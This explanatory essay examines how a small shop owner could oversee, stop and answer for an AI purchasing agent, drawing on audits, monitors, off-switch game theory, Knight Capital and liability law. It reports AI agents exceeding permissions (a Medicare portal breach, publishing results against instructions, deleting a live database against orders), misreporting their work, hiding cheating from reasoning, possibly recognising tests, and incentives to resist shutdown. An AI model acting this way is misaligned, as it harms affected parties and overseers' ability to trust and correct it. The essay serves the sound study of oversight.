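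| | Results easy to measure | Results hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Process well understood** | Reordering standard stock | Checking a new supplier's food-safety papers |
| **Process poorly understood** | Bargaining over prices | Keeping suppliers' goodwill |

For standard stock, the owner can either count what is on the shelves or check that the agent reordered when it should have. If the agent checks a supplier's papers carelessly, there may be no visible result until a customer falls ill, but the owner knows what a proper check involves and can look for those steps in the log. With bargaining, the owner may not know what makes a good bargainer but can compare this year's prices with last year's. Goodwill may not matter until the next shortage, and there is no procedure for keeping it.

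Understanding the process here means knowing what a good buyer does. An owner can confirm that the model asked for three quotes without knowing how the model works.

Results often come late and give little detail about what an agent did wrong. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that the small vending business Anthropic's model ran in 2025 had lost money by the end of the month. They stress that the failures occurred throughout the period, not in one bad output. An owner who saw only the monthly balance would have known that something was wrong, but not which decisions to correct.

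#### Relying on trained dispositions

In a laboratory, shared values are a reason to trust a colleague's goodwill. The nearest equivalent for an agent is whatever dispositions the developer trained into the model, which are a weaker basis for trust. A laboratory can review a scientist's record over many years, and colleagues see how the scientist behaves when a result is inconvenient. The shop owner had no part in the model's training and can't inspect it, and an update may make the agent's good record out of date.

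The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a reason to be cautious about this kind of trust. OpenAI discovered the model's scope failures because it could test for them. No comparable test exists for work in the last cell of the table, so the owner would rely most on the agent's dispositions in the work that provides the least evidence about them.

The owner could sensibly keep the work of maintaining goodwill with suppliers, which for a small shop might mean phoning the main ones once a month. The owner could also measure the result, for example by asking suppliers every quarter whether they would still give the shop credit. If the owner leaves goodwill to the agent, its conduct on checkable tasks is some evidence of how it will handle this work. An agent that skips food-safety paperwork on busy days probably shouldn't manage the shop's relationships. Good conduct on checkable tasks is weaker evidence,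 because it may not carry over to tasks where training didn't measure the result.

### Inspections and complaints

Legislatures have a larger version of the owner's problem, because thousands of officials carry out the laws they pass. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways for the US Congress to oversee these officials. In what they called police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, through hearings, reports and visits. In fire-alarm oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to examine the agency's decisions and complain, then acts on their complaints.

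McCubbins and Schwartz argued, in response to the common charge that Congress neglected oversight, that it mostly preferred alarms to patrols and had good reason to. When Congress patrols, it spends time on officials who have done nothing wrong and misses any violation outside the sample it checks. With alarms, other people do most of the searching and bring up the cases that bother voters. Their complaints also give legislators a chance to clarify what they meant by a vague law.

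#### What a sample can find

The shop's version of a patrol might be to read a random 5% of the agent's actions. That is ten a day, or 20 minutes' reading. If f is the share of actions the owner reads and k the number of breaches among them all, the chance that the sample contains at least one breach is roughly

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If the agent commits ten breaches in the 90 days, the chance of detecting at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The chance falls to 5% if it commits only one, however serious that breach is.

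| Breaches in 90 days | Chance that a 5% audit includes one | Share to audit for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 10 | 40% | 26% |
| 60 | 95% | 5% |

These figures hold only if the owner recognises a breach on reading it. People in Yan's experiment blocked only 59.6% of the actions that went too far. An owner who did no better would have about a 26% chance of finding at least one of the ten breaches.

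Audits are therefore much better at finding habits than single acts. If the agent breaks a small rule in one action out of a hundred, a sample of 900 will contain about nine cases, and very probably between three and 15. That is enough to show the owner that the habit exists and roughly how common it is. A transfer of the shop's savings to a fraudster would be one action in 18,000, so the sample would have a 5% chance of including it. The owner can improve those odds by reading every large payment and sampling the rest, but this helps only with acts that look serious in the log. The remark about the lease is a line in an ordinary email, so the chance of finding it stays at 5%.

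Some patterns don't show in a sample of single actions. A 5% audit would include at least one of the twelve $900 orders 46% of the time, but the owner would see nothing wrong with that order. Reading whole days, or all the agent's dealings with one supplier, would reveal them. But if the owner reads one day in twenty and all ten breaches fall on the same day, the chance of finding any drops from 40% to 5%.

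Audits can also deter human staff, because even a 5% risk of discovery may deter someone who could lose their job. The owner can't count on audits to deter an agent. Gardhouse and colleagues see a similar weakness in public regulation. They argue that existing arrangements for intermittent oversight don't equip regulators to watch agents effectively or to intervene.

#### Who can complain

Complaints can reveal a single harmful act, which sampling is most likely to miss, because the act often hurts someone who notices. If the agent cancels the baker's standing order, the baker knows by the next morning. The complaint might also show the owner that the mandate omitted something, much as McCubbins and Schwartz expected of complaints about vague laws.

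But plenty of harm goes unnoticed. A supplier whom the agent never contacted doesn't know about the lost sale, and customers may not notice that tea costs 2% more. Others notice the harm but can't trace it. The baker knows which shop cancelled, but a wholesaler who deals with dozens of buying agents may have only an email address, which is one reason for proposals to give agents identifiers.

People who know who is responsible for an agent's action still need a way to challenge it. Of the 63 public documents that Shi and DiFranzo audited, only one clearly showed how a user or an affected person could do so. They chose documents rich in technical detail, so the sample isn't representative. Developers may also have complaint channels they haven't disclosed, but an outsider would have trouble finding those.

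Giving everyone the log would be a poor substitute, because it contains other people's correspondence and the baker has no use for most of it. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that an affected person may need to know only which action involved them, what authority was claimed for it, which organisation is responsible and how to get it corrected.

### What changes when the agent is software

The owner, or more likely the software company, could fairly cheaply test an AI agent by simulating the same week hundreds of times, which an employer can't do with a human buyer. Suppose that in the simulated week a supplier asks when the lease ends. If the agent keeps the date to itself in all n runs, a standard rule of thumb puts the true failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence, so 300 clean runs suggest a rate below about 1%. Showing that a breach happens less than once in 18,000 actions would take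 about 54,000 actions without a breach.

That inference assumes that the simulation resembles the real work. Anthropic repeated its vending experiment with better models and oversight tools, including a second AI agent acting as chief executive. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, performance in the company's own offices improved substantially. But at the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

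It also assumes that the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, which may not be true. Volkswagen, for example, sold diesel cars whose software detected an emissions test and ran the engine more cleanly until the test was over. Engineers designed the software to do that, but a language model could learn to behave better in tests by accident, if the situations that rewarded good conduct in training looked like tests. GPT-6 Astra may have recognised the UK institute's exercises as simulations. The owner can compare the failure rate in tests with the rate in a random audit of real work. If the audit rate is clearly higher, the tests are a poor guide to how the agent behaves in real work.

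#### Reading the record

A log may record what the agent did but not why. Kolt doubts that monitoring will work well on agents, partly for this reason and partly because of their speed and scale.

Current models often write out some reasoning before they act, which helps people find out what they did. In one incident that OpenAI has described, a model told its user, and also wrote in its reasoning, that it was getting round a safeguard. An admission like that is a good reason to intervene. But GPT-6.1 Astra gave users inaccurate accounts of its own work, so the lack of an admission is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

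The evening summary has the same weakness, since the agent writes it. A short summary of many steps can also leave out the step that mattered. Shi and DiFranzo point out that one system may supply the action, its explanation and the statement of confidence in it. Only 4 of their 63 documents clearly showed a check by something sufficiently independent of the acting system.

Under a long-standing rule of bookkeeping, the person who pays the bills shouldn't also reconcile the accounts with the bank statement. Similarly, the shop owner can check the agent's summary against the bank statement, the suppliers' invoices and the boxes in the storeroom, none of which the agent produces. If the agent reported a payment it never made, the owner would find out within minutes. These checks wouldn't reveal what the agent told a supplier, so the owner also needs a log that the harness keeps and the agent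 can't edit.

None of this addresses Kolt's point about scale. He argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible, and part of that infrastructure will presumably be other software.

### A program that watches the agent

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes the company's experience with a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that OpenAI's earlier tests hadn't revealed. In one case it published results on a public website, although its instructions were to post them only on an internal channel. OpenAI took them down quickly, but several outsiders had already seen them and used them in their own work.

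OpenAI paused access to the model and returned it to limited use several weeks before 20 July, though the post gives no exact date for either step. In between, the company turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better, because it had found that its models got worse at this during long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory, whereas many older safeguards judge one action at a time. If the monitor detects signs that the model is evading a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

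To check the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved before. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be minor. OpenAI had seen no serious evasion of its safeguards since the model's return.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. OpenAI gives no catch rate and graded the misses itself. It also already knew about the situations and had used them to design the new safeguards. The finding that no serious evasion was seen depends partly on the same monitor, since people may never see what it misses. The earlier finding, that watching a small group of users revealed failures that testing hadn't, is stronger.

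With a monitor, the shop owner would still have work to do, but would review alarms instead of every action. If the monitor caught 90% of breaches and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless actions, ten breaches among 18,000 actions would produce 9 true alarms and about 180 false ones. The owner would read two alarms a day instead of 200 actions, but only about one alarm in 21 would be real. After a few weeks, the owner might well start dismissing alarms by reflex, as people do with permission prompts. OpenAI made the first version of its safeguards deliberately conservative and has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

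### The Medicare portal

OpenAI was slower to find a failure outside that limited deployment. In June 2026, one of its internal agents gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching public spending on medicine. The agent retrieved some non-public data, which OpenAI said included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The company also said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, rated the impact as low.

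The delays are better documented than those in most such incidents because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* and are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
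| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

The longest delay came before anyone at OpenAI knew about the access. The company evidently had records of the run, since it later used them to reconstruct the access, but they were stored among those of billions of other training and evaluation runs. It reviewed them only after other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code, in July. Without that second incident, the first might have stayed unknown for much longer, because a complete log shortens an investigation only once someone has a reason to start it.

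Nothing in the published timeline suggests that Services Australia, the injured party, had noticed the access before OpenAI's email. Its staff then checked the agency's own logs, which neither the agent nor its developer had written, to see whether the agent had done only what OpenAI described.

Another 29 days passed between OpenAI's internal record and its email. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. Some checking is reasonable, since a false report would waste the agency's time, but Services Australia confirmed the weakness within four days of reading the email. OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning in August. The email then sat for nearly 36 hours because it went to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times'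 *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. In *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI apologised for the access and said it should have handled its response better.

On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would require AI companies to report such behaviour immediately and to open their models to evaluation, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a dedicated regulator. The legislation is due in 2027.

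A reporting duty of this kind would probably have removed most of the 29 days, but none of the 54 days before them, because a company can't report what it hasn't found. If the duty begins only at discovery, it may even favour a company that doesn't look. To shorten the first delay, the law would also have to require companies to monitor their agents' runs as they happen or soon afterwards.

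## Stopping an agent and undoing its effects

When an owner finds that an agent has gone wrong, the obvious response is to switch it off. This nearly always works for a tool. If someone closes a translation program halfway through a page, they have half a translated page, and closing it affects nothing else.

Switching off an agent does not stop everything it has started. Suppose the shop owner switches off the purchasing agent on the afternoon of day 60. Two suppliers are already loading orders it placed that morning. Another supplier has an email in which the agent offered to take 40 cases if the price fell by a tenth, and may accept tomorrow, when the agent will not be running to read the reply. Five subagents are still bargaining with wholesalers because they run as separate programs. A standing order that the agent set up weeks ago on a wholesaler's website will go out on Friday. The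 baker has been baking to the agent's forecasts for a month.

### Four ways to intervene

"Switching off" can mean at least four operations, and each leaves something undone.

| Operation | What it does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Halts new steps but keeps the task, notes and permissions | Deadlines still pass and replies still arrive |
| Withdrawal of permissions | Cancels passwords, payment cards and other access | The program may still run, and existing orders stand |
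| Shutdown | Ends the program, its copies and its scheduled jobs | Nobody handles the open commitments |
| Repair | Cancels, returns, restores or pays for what the agent did | Whatever nobody can put back |

Pausing an agent is useful when its owner isn't yet sure what is wrong, because the agent can continue if the alarm was false. The main risk is that it resumes with outdated information. An agent paused on Wednesday may act on Friday as though Wednesday's prices still held, so it should recheck the facts before acting.

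Withdrawing an agent's permissions doesn't depend on its obedience, but may not take effect at once. Some services issue access tokens that stay valid for a fixed period, often an hour, and don't check whether permission has been withdrawn in the meantime. Withdrawing permissions can also interrupt a transaction. If an agent loses its card after paying a deposit, the shop it works for may miss the final payment and lose the deposit.

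For a full shutdown, the owner needs a list of everything the agent started. Someone also has to deal with the agent's notes, or a new copy that reads them may resume the abandoned plan.

Undoing an agent's effects often requires access and records that the other operations remove. An owner who starts by deleting the agent's email account may lose the only list of what it promised. It is usually better to pause the agent, withdraw its permission to spend, settle open matters and only then shut it down. When losses are growing quickly, the owner should withdraw permissions first.

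The stop function in Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers halting a system but leaves most of the work of undoing the system's effects to other rules. Developers also publish little about how to undo these effects. Shi and DiFranzo found a clear account of recovery in only two of the 63 documents they audited.

### The off-switch game

An off switch also has to keep working whatever the agent chooses to do. Stuart Russell has pointed out that a robot built only to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, even without a survival instinct, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

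*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when an agent would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the game, a robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either allows the action or stops it. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is uncertain how good the action would be for her.

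For the shop, let the action be a one-year contract with a new wholesaler. On the agent's information, the contract is worth +10 to the owner with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. No contract is worth 0. If the agent signs without asking, the average value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8

An owner who knows which kind of contract it is will allow the good one and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth

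0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The difference of 3.2 is the agent's incentive to defer, and it comes entirely from its uncertainty about the contract. If the agent were sure that the contract was good, signing and waiting would both be worth 10, and any chance of a mistaken refusal would make signing the better choice.

#### When the owner makes mistakes

If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever kind of contract it is, the value of waiting becomes

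0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 8 × e = 6 − 9.2e

This is above 2.8 as long as e is below about 0.35, so an owner who gets one decision in three wrong is still barely worth asking.

Even an owner who misses many bad contracts can be worth asking, provided they seldom refuse good ones. If the owner approves a bad contract, the shop is no worse off than if the agent hadn't asked, but refusing a good one loses 10. Waiting is worth 6 − 6w − 3.2m, where m is the share of bad contracts the owner misses and w is the share of good ones they wrongly refuse. The people in Yan's experiment who had to approve each action missed about 40% of those that went too far. An owner who missed the same share would be worth asking if they wrongly refused less than about 32% of good contracts. For an owner who missed 86%, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the limit would be about 7%.

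Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled error differently, assuming that people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later covered any pattern of belief and human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Some people shouldn't have the switch at all. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool alone, and an off switch would make the trip more dangerous.

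#### When stopping has a cost

The game treats stopping as free, which is reasonable for a robot that hasn't started. But by the time the agent asks about the new contract, it may already have cancelled next week's delivery from the old wholesaler. If stopping now costs c and the owner never errs, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × c = 6 − 0.4c

If stopping the contract does damage of 5, this falls to 4. If the damage is 8, it falls to 2.8, the same as signing without asking. Above 8, a well-informed owner would let even the bad contract go ahead because stopping it would do more damage, so the switch would add nothing even though it still worked.

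Costs also leave less room for mistakes, because an owner who wrongly stops a good contract now pays c as well.

| Cost of stopping | Value of waiting, unerring owner | Highest error rate at which waiting still pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 35% |
| 2 | 5.2 | 25% |
| 5 | 4.0 | 12% |
| 8 | 2.8 | 0% |

Asking the owner a question therefore becomes less useful after each step the agent takes that would be hard to undo.

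#### What the game leaves out

The result assumes that the agent aims to do what is best for the owner and treats a refusal as evidence about what is best. Nobody knows how to guarantee this in an agent built on a language model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model sometimes carried on without asking permission.

It also helps the argument that the owner knows at least as much as the agent. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, gave each side information the other lacked. In one of their examples, a person wants an agent to delete some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the agent knows which version its code suits. The four combinations are equally likely and have these values if the code runs:

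| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the person does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the agent runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code, the average rises to 1.75. An agent with exactly the person's goals would therefore bypass the person half the time.

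The conflict disappears if the agent can pass on everything it has seen, but smaller improvements can backfire. Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, means that the agent defers less under the best policy. A shop owner who reads a one-page summary of 200 emails has only limited communication with the agent, so improving the summary, as is usually advised, may not lead the agent to defer more.

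The game also has no penalty for asking. Garber and colleagues cite work by Freedman and Gleave showing that the original result depends on this assumption. In the shop example, an owner would gain nothing from being asked if the time and delay of each question reduced the owner's payoff by 3.2 or more.

Finally, the robot in the game acts only once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left repeated decisions to later work, and warned that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the game to many rounds, partly to represent a gradual loss of control. Pressing the switch in any round shuts the agent down permanently.

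The shop's numbers are harder to set in advance over many rounds. The error rate may rise during the day, since Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. The cost of stopping changes with the number of open orders. If an agent has an expected 90 days of useful work ahead and the owner stops it over one contract, all the remaining days are lost, so a single mistaken refusal can cost far more than the contract was worth.

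More uncertainty would make the agent more willing to wait but less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss in value grows when the robot has more actions to choose from, which suggests the loss could be large for an agent that chooses suppliers, prices and dates for a whole shop.

### Dismissing a buyer

A firm that dismisses a human buyer may still be bound by orders the buyer places afterward. In US common law, a principal can end an agent's actual authority by telling the agent, but apparent authority lasts as long as outsiders can reasonably believe the agent is still authorized. If a shop owner dismisses a buyer on Friday and the buyer orders tea on Monday from a wholesaler who hasn't heard, the shop may have to pay for it. The standard precaution is to notify everyone the buyer dealt with.

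It is unsettled how far this doctrine applies to software, but the same precaution makes sense. Suppliers who have exchanged emails with the purchasing agent for 60 days will keep trusting messages from its address. The owner should identify them from the bank statement and the log, then write to them. The kind of interface Desai and Riedl recommend would be more reliable than a letter, because a wholesaler's system could automatically reject orders from a cancelled account.

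Unlike a dismissed buyer, who at least knows about the dismissal, a subagent that nobody has told will carry on as before, and a supplier cannot tell that the subagent's authority has ended.

### Winding up a company or a bank

When a company fails, it still owes money and is owed money, so its affairs are settled before it ceases to exist. In a typical liquidation, the directors lose their powers and a liquidator takes over. The liquidator collects debts, sells what the company owns, pays creditors in the order set by law and deals with unfinished contracts.

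A failed bank needs faster treatment because its customers will want their money. In the United States, regulators often close a failing bank on a Friday and arrange for another bank to take over its deposits by the next business day. Since the 2008 financial crisis, the largest banks have also had to write plans for their own orderly failure.

The shop owner could write such a plan on one page before the agent starts. It would name the person who takes over the correspondence, specify which kinds of promises the shop will keep and which it will try to cancel, and give the location of an up-to-date list of open commitments. The harness should maintain that list, as it does the log.

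The comparison is weaker in two respects. Insolvency law can make creditors wait while the liquidator works, but the shop's suppliers don't have to wait. Directors must also by law help the liquidator, and can be penalized for lying. An agent has no such duty and faces no such penalties, so the owner may learn of a promise missing from the records only when a supplier asks the shop to keep it.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

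On 1 August 2012, a program at the US broker Knight Capital flooded the stock market with orders for about 45 minutes. The program acted in a shared environment faster than people could follow, although it had no discretion and wasn't an AI agent. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave a detailed account in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had written new code for its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function had once counted the shares it bought so that it would stop when an order was filled, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without testing the result. The new code reused the setting that had once switched the old function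 on. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, the old function started and kept buying and selling for customers whose orders it had already filled.

The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

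From about 8:01 that morning, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order.

Knight's staff then tried to find and fix the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those servers too. Disconnecting the router would not have required them to find the fault first.

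They had some reason to hesitate. The router normally handled 1% or more of all trading in listed US shares, so disconnecting it would have interrupted real customers' orders. That harm was much easier to see than the harm from leaving the router connected. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Such guidance lets people weigh the two harms before a malfunction happens.

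Stopping the router also didn't remove the positions, and Knight couldn't correct the prices at which others had already traded. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones.

### Rules for automated trading

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of failure, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which requires brokers to keep controls on the orders they send to the market. These controls must block orders that would exceed the firm's preset credit or capital limits, and orders that appear to be mistaken or duplicated. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them each year.

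Knight had reviewed its controls under the rule, but mostly by listing them and confirming that they worked. It hadn't considered what would happen if the router itself failed. In October 2011, it had lost nearly $7.5 million after a desk kept using test data once trading began, and it had fixed little beyond that one system. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the first under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

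European rules add an explicit way to stop. The British text, *Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires a trading firm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. In *Kill functionality* (2017), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) called an effective kill function essential for managing risk.

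The function cancels only unexecuted orders, which are offers that nobody has accepted, so completed trades stand. A companion regulation, which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reproduces as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, has trading venues cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member's own systems can't. It also provides for revoking completed trades when the venue's systems malfunction, but that wouldn't help a firm like Knight, whose own software was at fault.

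National supervisors have applied these rules differently on matters such as pre-trade controls and testing, so ESMA published a briefing for them in February 2026. The briefing also touches on the growing use of AI in trading.

The shop owner could copy much of this. Besides the spending cap at the bank, the owner could use a simple program to compare the agent's orders with the shop's sales, much as the SEC thought Knight should have compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. But a kill function depends on standard messages, a known set of venues and a label on every order. The agent's offer to take 40 cases is a sentence in an email, so a kill function couldn't find and cancel it.

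### A deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database. Lemkin, who posted about the events as they unfolded, said the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

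The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried Replit's rollback function himself, and it worked.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said customers could restore a whole project from backups with one click, and that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. Replit began separating development databases from live ones, and said it was working on a mode that would let the agent plan without changing anything.

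The public record consists mostly of what the two men wrote, but they agree on the main points. The instruction to make no changes failed, and the backup worked because it didn't depend on the agent. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could recover in minutes. An owner should therefore find out how to restore a backup, and try it once, before the agent starts work.

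Restoring a backup returns everything to an earlier moment, so a shop that restored Monday's records on Thursday would lose three days of correct entries along with the bad ones.

### Making steps easier to undo

An owner can arrange in advance for many of an agent's actions to be reversible. The agent can archive files instead of deleting them, and the harness can hold outgoing emails for an hour. The agent can also favour suppliers who accept returns, although they may charge more. If 2% of $900 orders are mistakes and each mistake loses half the order's price, the right to return an order is worth about $9, which would justify a surcharge of up to about 1%.

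An action is reversible in practice only if someone notices the mistake in time. An owner who reads a summary each evening can use a 24-hour right to cancel, but usually not a two-hour one. Backups that a company deletes after 30 days would not help with an error like the one at Medicare's portal, which OpenAI took up to 54 days to record. Reversible steps can also add up to something irreversible. If an agent places one $900 order a day and each can be cancelled within a day, an owner who notices the pattern on day 12 can cancel only the latest order.

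#### Staged commitment

Instead of asking whether the new wholesaler is good, the agent could place a trial order. Suppose the trial is a tenth the size of the full contract, does a tenth of the harm if the wholesaler is bad, and shows clearly which kind of wholesaler it is. If the trial goes well, the agent signs up for the rest. The average value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 5.68

Starting with a small trial order is nearly as good as asking an owner who never errs, and it requires no prediction. But the trial must reveal the problem before the next stage begins, and a wholesaler who sends fresh goods at first and stale ones later would pass. Some harms also don't shrink with the order, since one contaminated case can make a customer as ill as a hundred can.

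#### Compensating transactions

Some tasks involve several steps that each take effect immediately. In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed that databases handle such tasks as sagas. A saga is a sequence of small transactions, each paired with a compensating transaction that semantically undoes it. If a step fails, the system runs the compensations for the earlier steps, starting with the most recent.

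The agent might book a van, cancel the shop's usual tea delivery and order cheaper tea from out of town. If the out-of-town supplier backs out, the agent reinstates the usual delivery and then cancels the van. These compensations may not put everything back, because the van company may charge a fee and the usual supplier may have sold the tea to someone else. Each compensation is a new action taken after circumstances have changed, and it can fail like any other. The agent would have done better to leave the step that was hardest to reverse until last, cancelling the usual delivery only once the cheaper tea had arrived.

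Sometimes the best repair is to keep a mistaken promise. Desai and Riedl mention a business owner whose software quoted customers the wrong prices. He honoured the quotes and kept testing the software to prevent more errors.

#### What nobody can put back

Sharing information is the clearest case of an action that is hard to undo. Shi and DiFranzo point out that rolling back a code repository doesn't retract a message that an agent has already sent. A supplier who learns that the shop's lease is ending can still use that in the next negotiation, even after an apology. By the time OpenAI took down the results that its long-running model had published, outsiders had already used them in their own work.

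Lost time can't be recovered either. A shop with empty shelves in the week before Christmas can restock in January, but its customers will have bought their presents elsewhere. Money can make up for some of the lost sales, but not for an illness caused by spoiled food.

Other people also make decisions because of what an agent did. If the agent's forecasts led the baker to expect fewer orders, the baker may have laid off an assistant. The owner can correct the forecast and pay for the lost sales, but by then the assistant may have taken another job.

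## Who answers for an agent

The baker's assistant can't get the old job back, but somebody could pay for the weeks without wages. The rules on who answers for an agent determine who pays after control has failed. They also affect what happens beforehand, because people and companies take more care when they expect to pay for harm.

### How a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people weigh a crime's gain against the penalty and the chance of being caught. If G is the gain from a breach, p the chance of detection and F the penalty, the breach doesn't pay when

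p × F > G

Suppose a wholesaler secretly offers a human buyer $1,000 to place an order. If the shop owner could discover the payment only by auditing 5% of orders, the penalty has to exceed $20,000 to deter the buyer. Dismissal may be enough, because a buyer who earns $50,000 a year and needs six months to find another job loses $25,000.

The owner also has to recognise the breach when they see it. If owners do so at the 59.6% rate in Yan's experiment, the chance of detection falls to about 3% and the penalty has to exceed about $33,600 to deter the buyer, so dismissal is no longer enough.

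The owner can't make up for poor detection by raising the penalty indefinitely, because nobody can pay more than they have. If the most a person can lose is $8,000 in savings, a 5% chance of losing it deters only breaches worth less than $400. People also don't calculate as precisely as the formula assumes. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research in 2013 and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

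### What a penalty could mean for an AI agent

Kolt divides the usual sanctions against human agents into dismissal, legal penalties and informal sanctions such as a damaged reputation. None of them has an obvious effect on an AI agent, which by default does not value money or freedom. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". In their view, a penalty deters a robot only if somebody has programmed the robot to take the penalty into account.

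The shop owner could write in the purchasing agent's instructions that the agent will pay a fine for every breach. Language models learn from a lot of text about fines, so this sentence might change what the agent does. But any effect would come from the instruction itself, and would be the same if the owner never collected a fine. There is also little evidence that such sentences help. In 2024 the data scientist Max Woolf tested whether offering ChatGPT a tip or threatening it improved its writing, but the results were inconclusive.

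Penalties in training have a stronger effect, because they change the model. Becker's arithmetic applies here too. If a breach raises a model's score by 1 point and the grader catches 5% of breaches, the penalty must exceed 20 points, or training will on average reinforce the breach. Penalties can also teach a model to avoid detection. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, and the model learned to cheat without writing about it.

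One advantage of training over punishing an employee is that a single correction can reach every copy of the model. But the shop owner can't retrain the model, so the correction depends on the developer hearing about the breach.

Developers could try to make ordinary penalties work on agents by building them to care about their own money or survival, but Kolt thinks this could backfire. An agent with its own money would have a reason to put its interests before its principal's, a conflict that agency law exists partly to manage. An agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off.

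### Whose behaviour a penalty changes

People or companies therefore have to pay any fine for something an agent did. For the shop, that could be the owner, the software company that rents out the agent, or the developer of the model. The fine prevents future harm only if whoever pays it can address the cause.

Suppose agents like the shop's cause an average of $2,000 of harm to outsiders per shop each year. The owner could prevent $1,000 of this by reading every email before it goes out, but that would take $3,000 worth of time. The software company could prevent $1,500 of it with an automatic check that costs $100 per shop.

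The software company will install the check if it has to pay for the harm. An owner who has to pay won't read the emails, because the time this takes is worth more than the losses it prevents. The owner would pay extra for an agent with the check, but only if they could tell which agents had one. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 for placing the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, which in this example is the software company.

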